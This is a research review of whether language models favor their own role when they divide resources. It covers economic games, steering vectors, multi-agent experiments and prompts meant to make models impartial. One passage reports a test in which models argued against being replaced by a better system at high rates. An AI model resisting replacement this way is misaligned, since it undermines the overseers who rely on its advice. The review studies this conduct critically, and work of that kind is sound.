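A model could learn fairness norms from the text it first learns to predict or from later training in how to respond to users. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama 3 8B had a strong internal tendency toward cooperation before the later training, which partly restrained that tendency. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models from before and after the later training. In games with many rounds, the earlier versions better predicted what people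 did in 213 of 235 comparisons. The later versions better predicted one-shot games, where their predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution. Later training therefore seems to favor textbook answers, which may be selfish, as well as fair ones. But predicting what people will do is a different task from dividing money.

### Finding the features behind a gift

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* looks for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B, using a $100 dictator game. Its two prompts differ in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. On average, the model gave away 46.4% of the money with neither word, 49.1% when called generous and 22.1% when called selfish, so most of the difference between the two prompts comes from the word "selfish".

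These averages come from the model's probabilities for its next word. If it assigned 60% to "50", 20% to "0" and the rest to words that aren't amounts, the average gift would be (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.8 = 37.5.

A model processes a prompt in layers, and its activity in each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites this activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction, which is also a list of numbers, and often corresponds to a recognizable idea.

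To find the relevant features, they subtracted the activity under the selfish prompt from the activity under the generous prompt:

difference = activity(generous) − activity(selfish)

They then scored each feature by multiplying the difference by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the results. For example, if the activity had only two numbers, (5, 1) under the generous prompt and (2, 5) under the selfish one, the difference would be (3, −4). A feature with direction (0.6, −0.8) would score 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so it would capture the whole difference. A feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) would score 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

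They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts with different amounts and wordings, including synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". A feature stayed on the list only if it was among the 1,000 strongest in its layer for all nine pairs and its score always had the same sign. They took the top 2,048 of these, about one in 4,000 of all features. Most were in the middle layers.

The researchers also checked how active these features were in unrelated tasks. They labeled 328 features "System 2" because they were relatively more active in tasks such as math problems, and 327 "System 1" because they were relatively more active in quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. The labels describe only these activity patterns and don't imply that the model has the two ways of thinking that people may have.

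### Changing the features

A feature that differs between the two prompts might have no effect on the gift. To check, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the selfish prompt, a method called *activation patching*.

| Features replaced | Fall in average gift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System 2 | 10.3 |
| System 1 | 1.0 |
| Random unclassified features, same number | 0.6 |

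The System 2 features alone produced more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. The reverse replacement raised giving under the selfish prompt.

The researchers then combined the System 1 and System 2 features into a *steering vector*, a list of numbers they could add to the model's activity under the neutral prompt:

new activity = old activity + α × steering vector

The vector is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by how much that feature's activity differed between the original two prompts. A positive α moved gifts toward an equal split, and a negative α moved them toward zero. The same vector also worked in a trust game, where the model sends money to another player, the amount triples, and the other player may return some. The model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1.

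It is less clear what the vector represents. In the ultimatum game, a positive α raised both the offers the model made and the minimum it would accept as a responder. Altruism wouldn't explain the higher minimum, but a norm of equal splitting would fit both changes.

Both could also come from a tendency to answer with larger numbers. In every dictator prompt printed in the paper, the model answers with the amount the other player gets, so a more generous answer is always a larger number. The researchers tested for a general effect on numbers with three short puzzles, and steering barely changed the answers. But each puzzle has one right answer, which steering may change less easily than a choice about sharing. Asking how much the model keeps would be a better check, because a vector for generosity should then make the number smaller.

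### Control vectors in the Federal Reserve paper

Cook and colleagues also steered models, but without breaking their activity into features. They wrote pairs of prompts based on the currency-trader version of the dictator game. One prompt in each pair described the model as, for example, "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent". They subtracted the model's activity under the fair prompt from its activity under the rational one to get a *control vector*, with a separate part for each layer. They then multiplied the vector by a strength *s* and added it to the model's activity as it processed a new prompt. A positive *s* pushes the model toward self-interest and a negative *s* toward fairness, the reverse of α in the altruism study.

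In the plain dictator game, a stronger positive push tended to move offers toward zero, and a negative push moved them toward half. Even Gemma 3, which normally gave nothing, moved toward equal splits at extreme strengths. In the currency game that supplied the vector, the shifts were mostly slight. Cook and colleagues plot about 100 answers at each strength but don't report how far the vector moves the gift on average.

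In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from the model's answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a coworker. Adding the vector raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Subtracting it had a weaker effect, and subtracting a large amount of it raised gifts again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model.

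Steering also has limits outside these games. In the job-search problem, Cook and colleagues could use steering to make Phi 4 more or less patient, but it had no effect on Gemma 3.

### Why a generosity vector doesn't reveal the model's position

The patching results are good evidence that certain features can cause Llama 3.1 8B to give, because patching random features had little effect. Adding a vector is weaker evidence about how a model normally decides, since a large enough vector may change the answer through a process the model doesn't normally use.

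Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had a vector that controlled cooperation in Llama 3 8B. When they repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a second vector that pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Adding either one at several layers changed the model's choices. They then set the activity along each direction to a fixed value at a single point in the model. This could raise the probability of cooperation to 92.5% with the original vector, but never above 51% with the new one. Only the original vector, then, seems to lie on a path the model normally uses to make the decision.

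Neither kind of evidence shows that a feature represents the model's own position. In the altruism study, the model is the allocator in both prompts, so any activity that represents "I am the one who keeps the rest" should be much the same in both. Subtracting the activity on one prompt from the activity on the other largely removes this shared part, so the method is poorly suited to finding it.

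Cook and colleagues' vector depends even less on the model's position. In their currency prompt, the model has to say what a trader should do, so it isn't a party to the deal, but the vector also changes what the model gives when it is a player. This suggests that the vector represents an attitude toward payoffs that applies to whoever is deciding.

### What a test of position would need

To look for a feature that represents the model's assigned position, researchers would need pairs of prompts that differ only in that position, such as "You are the head of department A" and "You are the head of department B." They would also have to swap the departments' names and order, or they might find a feature for the letter A instead. A feature for the model's own position should also carry over to new roles, such as buyer and seller.

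The last step would be to swap that feature's values between the two prompts. The imaginary model that favors its own side gives A 60 units when it heads A, 45 when it heads B and 50 as a bystander. The table shows how many units A should receive after each of two changes inside this model.

| Change inside the model | Prompt says it heads A | Prompt says it heads B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45 |
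| Position swapped | 45 | 60 |
| Self-favoring removed | 50 | 50 |

Swapping the position should reverse the favoritism. A vector that only makes the model fairer or more generous would reduce what it keeps in either role, but wouldn't make it favor the other department. After the swap, the model should still answer correctly when asked which department the prompt says it heads. Otherwise, the swap may only have made it misread the prompt.

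No published study seems to run a test like this on dividing resources, but some include parts of it. Sun and Zhang built one vector for the model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from the other player. The second vector was better at changing the model's predictions of what the other player would give, so the two are at least partly separate. But the vectors differ in the task as well as the person, because the model decides its own gift and predicts the other player's.

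Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found an internal direction that responds when someone harms the model in a conversation but not when the user describes their own suffering. This suggests that models can represent the same kind of event differently depending on whom it affects, though it doesn't show that they track which payoff is theirs.

In the closest test, Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*) placed identical text in the model's own message, the user's message or the system prompt. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal activity distinguished the model's own message from the other two. They could then edit that activity to make a user's message look like the model's own, or the reverse.

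They tested the edits in a number-guessing game in which one player writes a message announcing that they have chosen the secret number. If the model wrote the message, it should invite the other player to guess, and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. In each of the nine combinations of model, mode and prompt where the game worked as a test, at least one edit shifted the model's role in the predicted direction, and none shifted it in the opposite direction.

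This edit changes the model's role without changing its attitude, as a test of self-favoring requires. But the game has no payoffs, and "self" here means the author of a message. In most allocation experiments, the system prompt or the user tells the model which department or group it belongs to, so knowing who wrote the text isn't enough to identify the model's share. To test self-favoring, researchers would have to find the activity that links the model to department A, edit it, and measure how many units each department gets.

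## Agents with their own targets in shared tasks

A player in a dictator game makes one decision and knows every payoff. An agent that orders stock for a warehouse, by contrast, has a target, such as keeping costs down, usually set by a principal. It can see its own stock but perhaps not its supplier's, and it orders every week, so each order affects later ones.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) call an agent's own targets "individualized objectives". These are the interests of the agent or its user, which the agent can pursue even when they conflict with the interests of other agents or the whole system. If one agent plans the code for a project, another writes it and a third reviews it, they have different jobs but no individualized objectives.

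An agent that lowers its own costs and raises everyone else's may be favoring itself, but it may also have failed to foresee the harm or have done what its prompt asked. In three experiments, agents put their own results ahead of the group's. None of the experiments had an agent make the same choice from different positions or compared it with a neutral allocator, so they can't measure self-favoring directly.

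### Four agents in a supply chain

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Beer Distribution Game, a simulation that researchers have long used with people. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each place one order per period for 20 periods. Customers buy a random number of units, from 0 to 8, each period, and only the retailer sees this demand. Deliveries take two periods, and the manufacturer needs three periods to make new stock. Each player pays 0.5 per period for every unit it has in storage and 1 for every unit it has failed to deliver.

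Jiang and colleagues ran each setup 32 times. In some setups, they put one stronger model (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5) among three weaker ones from the same developer (DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1). When the stronger model was the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, its own costs fell, but the supply chain's total cost rose above that of a chain with four weaker models. This pattern disappeared when every agent could see everyone's stock and unfilled orders. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents were self-interested and short-sighted, and that sharing information corrects both problems.

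The evidence for short-sightedness is stronger than that for self-interest. Suppose the wholesaler wants 12 units in stock, has 4, and is waiting for a delivery of 8. It only needs to order enough to replace what it sells. If it ignores the delivery and orders another 8, it ends up with 8 units too many, which cost it 4 per period. The distributor may also mistake the extra order for higher demand. The agents gave too little weight to incoming stock in every setup, even those with shared information.

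The next table shows the chain's total cost when the same model held all four positions.

| Model | Own information only | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 |

Without shared information, the chain's costs were 35% lower with four copies of DeepSeek-R1 than with four copies of DeepSeek-V3, although both models had the same target. Agents that each minimize their own costs can evidently do much less damage if they do it skillfully. A stronger model also made orders somewhat steadier when it was the retailer, the only agent that sees customer demand. Missing information therefore probably explains much of the harm that a stronger model did in other positions.

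The agents were also following instructions to minimize cost and, without shared information, to consider only their own situation. The shared-information prompt included both the other agents' figures and a request for "globally optimal decisions", so the improvement may come partly from that request.

Moving the stronger model through all four positions shows where it helps or harms the chain, but not whether it favors its own position, because the information changes with the position. A better test would let every agent see the whole chain, tell each one to minimize the total cost, and compare the result with that of a neutral model that places all four orders. Agents that still shifted costs onto the others would be favoring themselves.

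### Paying to warn another agent

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) designed a game in which an agent must give up some reward to help another. Two agents each have a case with several options of known value. One option in each case is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either answer a question about its own case, which earns 0.35, or lose 0.10 to identify the other's unsafe option. An agent that identifies the unsafe option can post a warning before both agents choose. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing its own best safe option, and each earns another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

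If both agents help and everything goes well, each earns 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55, compared with 0.35 if both keep to their own cases. But an agent that helps gives up 0.45 for a chance at 0.50, so it expects to gain only if it thinks the pair will succeed more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Paid to help (%) | Earned the reward for its own case (%) | Both chose correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
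| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 | 10 | 78 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27 | 71 | 0 |

Fable 5 looks selfish here, but it looked generous when Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script that always did its part. In this version, helping guaranteed success, and success was always worth 1 to the pair. Malenfant varied how much of that went to the model being tested, whose gain from helping was

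its share − 0.35 − the price of the information.

With a share of 0.40 and a price of 0.10, the model loses 0.05 by helping, while its partner gains at least 0.60. A model that weighted both agents' payoffs equally would help. The table shows how often three models helped when their own gain was slightly negative, zero or slightly positive.

| Model | Loses 0.05 (%) | Breaks even (%) | Gains 0.05 (%) |
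|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 69 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 3 | 99.8 |

Across all cases where helping meant a loss, Fable 5 helped 98% of the time and Opus 4.8 helped 46%. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. All the models could nearly always tell which option benefited them more, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the differences.

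Sol's jump from 0% to 100% is the closest thing to self-favoring in these three experiments, because its choice depended on its own share of a fixed reward. Sol could also have been obeying instructions, since the test made its own payoff its objective. In the full game, Sol still helped 70% of the time at a price of 0.30, although helping would lose it 0.15 even with a perfectly reliable partner. At that price, the pair does equally well whether both agents help or both keep to their own cases. Sol may therefore have acted in the pair's interest in the full game and in its own interest in the scripted one.

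Fable 5's low rate in the full game could reflect doubts about its partner or difficulty playing the game. Only about half of its answers had a valid format, and the information it paid for rarely reached the other agent.

Two agents can also succeed without helping each other. When Malenfant had Muse Spark improve its own instructions to earn a higher score, its success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but it almost stopped paying for information. It had learned that the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant reversed that pattern, the success rate fell to zero.

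The two agents' positions are identical, so swapping them would not show whether a model favors its own role, and the main experiments have no neutral allocator. A researcher could add one by asking an uninvolved model whether the agent should help. The agent's prompt would also have to leave out any instruction to maximize its own payoff. If a model recommended helping at a loss of 0.05 when it was uninvolved but refused when it was the agent, it would be favoring its own role.

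### Contributing to a common pool

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a public-goods game, where they decide how much to put into a common pool. Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds and receive 20 tokens in each. The simulation multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, whatever each agent contributed. If all seven share one pool, a contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but returns only 1.6 / 7 ≈ 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

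In each round, agents also choose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. Both totals include a separate allowance of 20 tokens.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less (%) | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
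| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 39.8 |

People contributed an average of 18.3 in the 2006 experiment that the game copies. The models trained to reason, in the last five rows, contributed less than the other models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models toward choices that are rational for the individual but bad for the group. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, which suggests that other differences between the models matter too. That comparison is weak, because o3-mini's high setting had only one run, as did o1-preview.

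In a single round, an agent that cares only about its own tokens does best by contributing nothing. Over 15 rounds, contributing nothing left o1-mini's agents with fewer tokens than GPT-4o's. They also chose the group with rewards and punishments only 28% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o's agents. That choice is a better sign of poor foresight than their lower earnings, which don't prove it because one agent can't make the other six cooperate.

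The prompts don't state a goal, so agents that contribute little aren't following an explicit target. But each agent is told the name of the game and its earnings so far, and is asked for the "best strategy" when it picks a group. A model could reasonably infer that it should maximize its earnings, or it could recall the textbook answer. Agents whose contributions fell over time cited game-theoretic equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than cooperative agents did. The exact wording probably isn't the main cause of the low contributions, since a more narrative prompt had little effect on Llama and o1-mini.

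All seven agents hold the same position, and no neutral allocator recommends how much each should contribute. A model would be favoring itself if it recommended 20 tokens for everyone but contributed none itself, but it would only be pessimistic if it recommended zero for everyone.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and later results are mixed. In the final round of Bin Tareaf's public-goods game, the two smaller Qwen3 models contributed everything, the 14B model contributed half, and the 32B model contributed nothing. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the larger model contributed 79% and the smaller one 48%.

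### When favoring a role is a fault

Self-favoring is a fault in a model that acts as an arbiter, but not necessarily in one that acts as an advocate. An advocate acts for one principal, and the other people involved normally know this and can look after their own interests. An arbiter decides between people who rely on it to treat them alike. A model that sets the budgets for two departments is an arbiter, even if its prompt also makes it the head of one of them. An AI system is also an arbiter when a company consults it about whether to replace it.

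In the supply chain, whether the agents are wrong to favor their own businesses depends on who owns the four businesses. If they are separate companies, each agent is an advocate whose job is to cut its own company's costs. If one company owns them all, all four agents work for it, and it pays for the damage they cause. Even then, the fault lies mostly with the agents' separate targets, which the company could replace with a shared target of reducing the total cost.

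Advocates also have duties to other people. Most people would expect a seller's agent to mention a dangerous defect, even if that lowered the price. If the hazards in Malenfant's game were real, Fable 5's willingness to give a warning at a small loss would be easier to defend than Sol's refusal, although Sol followed its assigned objective more closely.

Agents can produce an unfair result even when each one serves its user properly. Lee and colleagues give the example of agents for well-resourced users taking most of the appointments. They propose that the platform limit each agent's share or give some users priority, neither of which depends on the agents being impartial.

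### What people consider appropriate

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports two experiments on how people judge a model that plays for someone else. In the first, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate each whole-pound split of £10 was in a dictator game. Half rated a person's decisions, and half rated the decisions of a model that a person had delegated the task to. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what they thought others would consider appropriate.

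Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. By this standard, acting for a principal doesn't entitle a model to keep more. But people rated the model's decision lower than a person's whenever the recipient got £7 or less, which was the case in eight of the eleven splits. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest difference was 0.21, for a gift of £4. Even an equal split scored 0.20 lower when the model made it. Greed can't explain that difference, so people may partly object to leaving the decision to a machine.

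In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They judged rejections by a model acting for a person to be about as appropriate as rejections by the person directly. So a model doesn't seem to break a norm when it turns down a low offer on someone's behalf, even though that person ends up with nothing.

People found it more appropriate to reject an offer when a model had made it, but the difference was significant only for offers above half. This is hard to explain as punishment for unfairness. Perhaps turning down a generous offer seems less rude when the offer comes from a machine.

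In both experiments, the model acted for one of the two players. Participants didn't judge a model that both players had asked to divide the money, so the results don't show whether people hold an arbiter to a stricter standard. People may also accept harder bargaining from a model when the person it represents already owns what is at stake.

### What developers want their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to serve a principal within limits that protect other people. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should be helpful to the people it works with or for, and to society, without being unsafe, unethical or deceptive. Its principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and their users, according to The Decoder. Claude should also be courteous to AI agents that are not its principals, according to a passage quoted in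 *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*. A Claude agent that negotiates for a buyer may therefore seek a good price but may not deceive the seller to get it.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its guidelines, the Model Spec, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first. Another value is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Models should also account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

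These guidelines describe intended behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

Care for everyone affected doesn't determine how many units department A should get. Professional norms depend on the profession, since a negotiator may argue for one side, unlike a judge. Whoever writes the system prompt therefore has to make clear which job the model has. "You are the head of department A" suggests that the model is an advocate, even if both departments expect an arbiter.

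## Whether instructions to be impartial change the allocation

A company that wants its model to act as an arbiter can tell it in the system prompt to be fair or objective. Such instructions often change how a model divides resources, but most studies measured only whether the split became more equal or met a standard of fairness, not whether the model's own position still affected the split. The best evidence on that comes from the software-upgrade test, where a request for objectivity clearly reduced self-favoring in one of three models, though much of it remained.

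### Five kinds of instruction

The table shows how each kind of instruction might read for a model that heads department A and sets the budgets of A and B.

| Instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Be fair | Divide the budget fairly. |
| Meet a named standard | Leave the worse-off department with as much as possible. |
| Act as a neutral party | Decide as an outsider would. |
| Disregard your position | Decide as if you did not know which department you head. |
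| Imagine that everyone does the same | Consider what would happen if every department head decided this way. |

A model told to be fair can still choose which standard of fairness to apply, and may choose the one that gives its assigned role more. Instructions that name a standard limit this choice, but often leave several allocations that meet the standard. In problem 6 of Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire, two envy-free allocations differ only in whether person 2 gets goods worth 60 or 40. Problem 5 has 28 envy-free allocations. A model assigned one of the positions could pick whichever envy-free allocation is best for that position.

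### More equal or more impartial

Suppose department A has more work than department B, and a model assigned to neither gives A 60 of 100 units. The table shows how many units this imaginary model gives A with no instruction and after each of three instructions that have different effects.

| Effect of the instruction | Model heads A | Model is a bystander | Model heads B | Average self-favoring |
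|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 70 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Evens out the split | 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Removes self-favoring | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Overcorrects | 50 | 60 | 70 | −10 |

In the second row, the model still favors its own department as much as before, but a researcher would see this only by also testing it as head of B. When the model is head of A, the allocation falls from 70 to 60 in both the second and third rows, so a researcher who tested only that role might conclude that both instructions had made it impartial.

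### Asking for fairness

The word "fair" affects how models divide resources. Hosseini and Khanna replaced the request for the fairest allocation with a request for the "most desirable" one, or for "an allocation". All four models then mostly maximized the total value, which they did less often when asked for fairness. The models were bystanders, so this result doesn't measure self-favoring. When Hosseini and Khanna assigned the models positions, the prompt still asked for a fair allocation, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to problem 6 favored whichever position it held. Asking for fairness therefore doesn't always prevent self-favoring.

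*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* tests fairness instructions in a longer task. The model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks one at a time to twelve members, played by smaller models. The chosen member earns a commission whether or not it succeeds. The standard prompt already includes an instruction to assign work "fairly and efficiently".

The fairness score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. The coefficient is the sum of the differences in task count between every pair of members, divided by *n*² × the average count, where *n* is the number of members. If four members get 25, 5, 5 and 5 tasks, three pairs differ by 20 and the rest by 0, so the sum is 60. The average is 10, so the coefficient is 60 / (4² × 10) = 0.375 and the fairness score is 0.625.

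With the standard prompt, the 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while assigning tasks at random scored 0.82. An unequal distribution can be reasonable because the members differ in ability and the prompt also asks for efficiency. Some of the inequality is harder to defend, because Grok 4's assignments closely followed members' initial test scores (a correlation of 0.88) but only loosely followed their returns on the actual tasks (0.26).

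The researchers then added one of four appeals to the prompt for ten of the models. A promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position and a warning that an unfair mayor risked dismissal each raised the fairness score by an average of 0.08. Moral appeals to justice and to the team's shared values raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Average efficiency fell with all four appeals, and most with the promise and the warning. No model reached the fairness score of random assignment.

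The researchers conclude that incentives work better than moral arguments. But the incentives, a promise and a warning, come after the sentence "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", while the moral arguments explain why fairness is good. The direct command alone might account for the difference. The incentives also give the mayor a personal stake in looking fair, which an impartial allocator shouldn't need.

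Limiting the length of answers had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. When nine models had to explain each choice in one short sentence, fairness fell in eight of them, by about 0.08 on average across all nine. Hunyuan-TurboS dropped from 0.45 to 0.26. In the detailed results, efficiency rose in five models and fell in four, although the researchers describe the change as a shift toward efficiency. A company that asks for brief answers could undo the benefit of a fairness instruction.

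In all of these tests, the mayor has only one position and no tasks of its own to protect. The instructions made the distribution more or less equal, but the benchmark can't show whether they would stop a mayor from favoring its own district.

### Naming the standard

Hosseini and Khanna also specified a standard, either by making it the model's objective or by assigning a persona who "cares" about it. The table shows how often models met each standard when it was their objective, averaged over four problems.

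| Model | Perfectly equal (%) | Maximin (%) | Envy-free (%) | Highest total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 48 | 34 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 62 | 28 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 27 | 15 | 71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 | 6 | 63 |

The allocation with the highest total value is the easiest to find, because the model only has to give each good to whoever values it most. A perfectly equal allocation is much harder to find. GPT-4o and Claude usually chose the equal allocation when they could pick from a list, so their low rates here probably reflect difficulty finding it more than reluctance to share equally.

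The instructions helped in some cases. In one problem, with three goods and 5 units of money, there is only one way to make everyone equally well off without wasting anything. GPT-4o found a perfectly equal allocation in 8% of its answers with neither instruction, 21% with the persona and 37% with the objective.

Hosseini and Khanna see little difference overall between assigning a persona and stating an objective, but all four models met the maximin standard less often with the persona. In the problem with money, Claude met the standard 77% of the time when maximin was the objective and 8% of the time when the persona cared about it. A developer who wants a model to follow a particular standard should probably state it as the task.

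The models were bystanders in these tests too, so the results show whether they could follow a standard, but not whether following it would have removed a role effect. In principle, following the standard should remove the effect if only one allocation meets it and the model can find that allocation.

### Asking for objectivity

The software-upgrade test is more informative because each model judges the same upgrade from both sides. Migliarini and colleagues added one sentence at a time to the prompt. The table shows the self-preservation rate (how often a model favored its own position both times) in each case.

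| Added sentence | Qwen3-30B Instruct (%) | Qwen3-30B Thinking (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 33.2 | 54.8 |
| The model is an honest, helpful and harmless assistant | 77.4 | 35.3 | 48.9 |
| Nobody knows how well the model performs | 75.0 | 19.8 | 44.5 |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Be objective and consider the company's benefit | 48.3 | 27.4 | 38.2 |
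| Accept replacement by a superior model | 32.1 | 3.2 | 12.2 |

The request for objectivity, "provide an objective perspective, even if it conflicts with your personal interests", is the closest to an impartiality instruction. It lowered Qwen3-30B Instruct's rate by 28 percentage points, while the three sentences above it in the table changed the rate by about two points at most.

The effect on the other two models is less certain. Gpt-oss-20b's rate fell by 17 points, but it also fell by 10 when the prompt said that nobody knew how well the model performed. The Thinking version's rate, which varied widely between runs, fell less after the request for objectivity than after two sentences unrelated to objectivity.

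The net role effect, which subtracts the cases in which a model went against its own position both times, would be a better measure. Migliarini and colleagues don't report those cases for the prompts with added sentences, but the net effect can't exceed the self-preservation rate. With the request for objectivity, that rate was 48.3% for Qwen3-30B Instruct, so the net effect fell from 76.5 points with no added sentence to at most 48.3, a drop of at least 28 points.

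The instruction to accept replacement had a larger effect, but it favors one answer. A model could follow it by recommending every upgrade, which would reduce its self-preservation rate to zero even if some upgrades weren't worthwhile. The instruction may also have made the Thinking version too deferential, since its 3.2% rate is close to that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to argue against itself.

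Migliarini and colleagues take the remaining 32.1% in Qwen3-30B Instruct as a sign that self-preservation competes with explicit instructions. However, the instruction applies only if a "superior" model emerges, so a deployed model isn't openly disobeying when it argues that a small improvement in test scores doesn't make the new system superior.

Other attempts to make models neutral had no effect or an unwanted one. Lehr and colleagues' instruction to be neutral and unbiased did not change Gemini's preference for its own name. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) presents a test of how far models trust people's reports, with or without a description of the person. An instruction to treat the descriptions as irrelevant led the model to decline to assess most of the people, including those with no description, which in a budgeting task would mean leaving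 the budget undivided.

### Deciding without knowing one's position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, gender or talents. Not knowing their position prevents them from favoring it, but doesn't determine which allocation they should choose.

Suppose three people can have either an equal allocation, which leaves them with a well-being of (10, 10, 10), or an unequal one, which leaves them with (2, 12, 22). If they know their positions and care only about themselves, the first person wants the equal allocation and the other two want the unequal one. Behind the veil, there are two well-known ways to decide:

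- **Equal chances.** The economist John Harsanyi assumed that the chooser is equally likely to become any of the three people and wants the highest expected well-being. The unequal allocation offers (2 + 12 + 22) / 3 = 12, so it beats the equal one, which offers 10.
- **Priority to the worst off.** Rawls argued for arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. The worst-off person gets 10 under the equal allocation and only 2 under the unequal one, so the equal allocation wins.

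Both methods are impartial, because each gives the same answer whichever position the chooser really holds. A researcher therefore can't call a model partial just because it chose the unequal allocation.

Choosing the equal allocation doesn't prove that a model gives priority to the worst off, either. If the numbers were dollars, someone with an equal chance of receiving each share might prefer a certain $10 to a gamble that could leave them with $2. For example, if well-being grows with the logarithm of money, average well-being is 2.30 under the equal allocation and 2.09 under the unequal one.

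Neuman proposes a test that would help separate these possibilities. The model would be given no identity (the default condition), be given a particular one (situated), or not know which position it will hold (veiled). Two further versions would tell the model its chances of ending up in each position, either equal for every person or based on the size of each group. Neuman reports no results from this design.

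The table shows the two allocations under some of these conditions. In the first three rows, the three positions belong to groups of equal size. In the last row, 60% of people are in the group that gets 2 under the unequal allocation, and 20% are in each of the other two, so the unequal allocation averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 22 = 8.

| What the model knows | Model that wants the most for itself | Model that maximizes the average | Model that protects the worst off |
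|---|---|---|---|
| It will get 10 or 2 | Equal | Unequal | Equal |
| It will get 10 or 22 | Unequal | Unequal | Equal |
| It has equal chances of each position | Unequal | Unequal | Equal |
| It has a 60% chance of being in the group that gets 2 | Equal | Equal | Equal |

When a model has an equal chance of being in each role, a selfish model makes the same choice as one that cares about everybody's average. The veil is designed to produce this match, so a veiled choice alone can't show whether a model is impartial. A researcher also needs the situated conditions, where only the selfish model changes its answer between the first two rows.

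Neuman also suggests using invented groups, such as Orins, Belans and Taves, so that models can't rely on what they have learned about real groups. Another test would make a historically dominant group the worst off, to see whether the model protects the people who are actually disadvantaged or the group it usually associates with disadvantage.

According to Neuman, a language model may come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser than a person can, because it has no class or race of its own to forget. This advantage is weaker once a prompt assigns a role. A model that reads "You are the head of department A" and must then decide as if it didn't know this still has the role in its context. Leaving the role out of the prompt is more reliable, since a model can't favor a role it has no information about.

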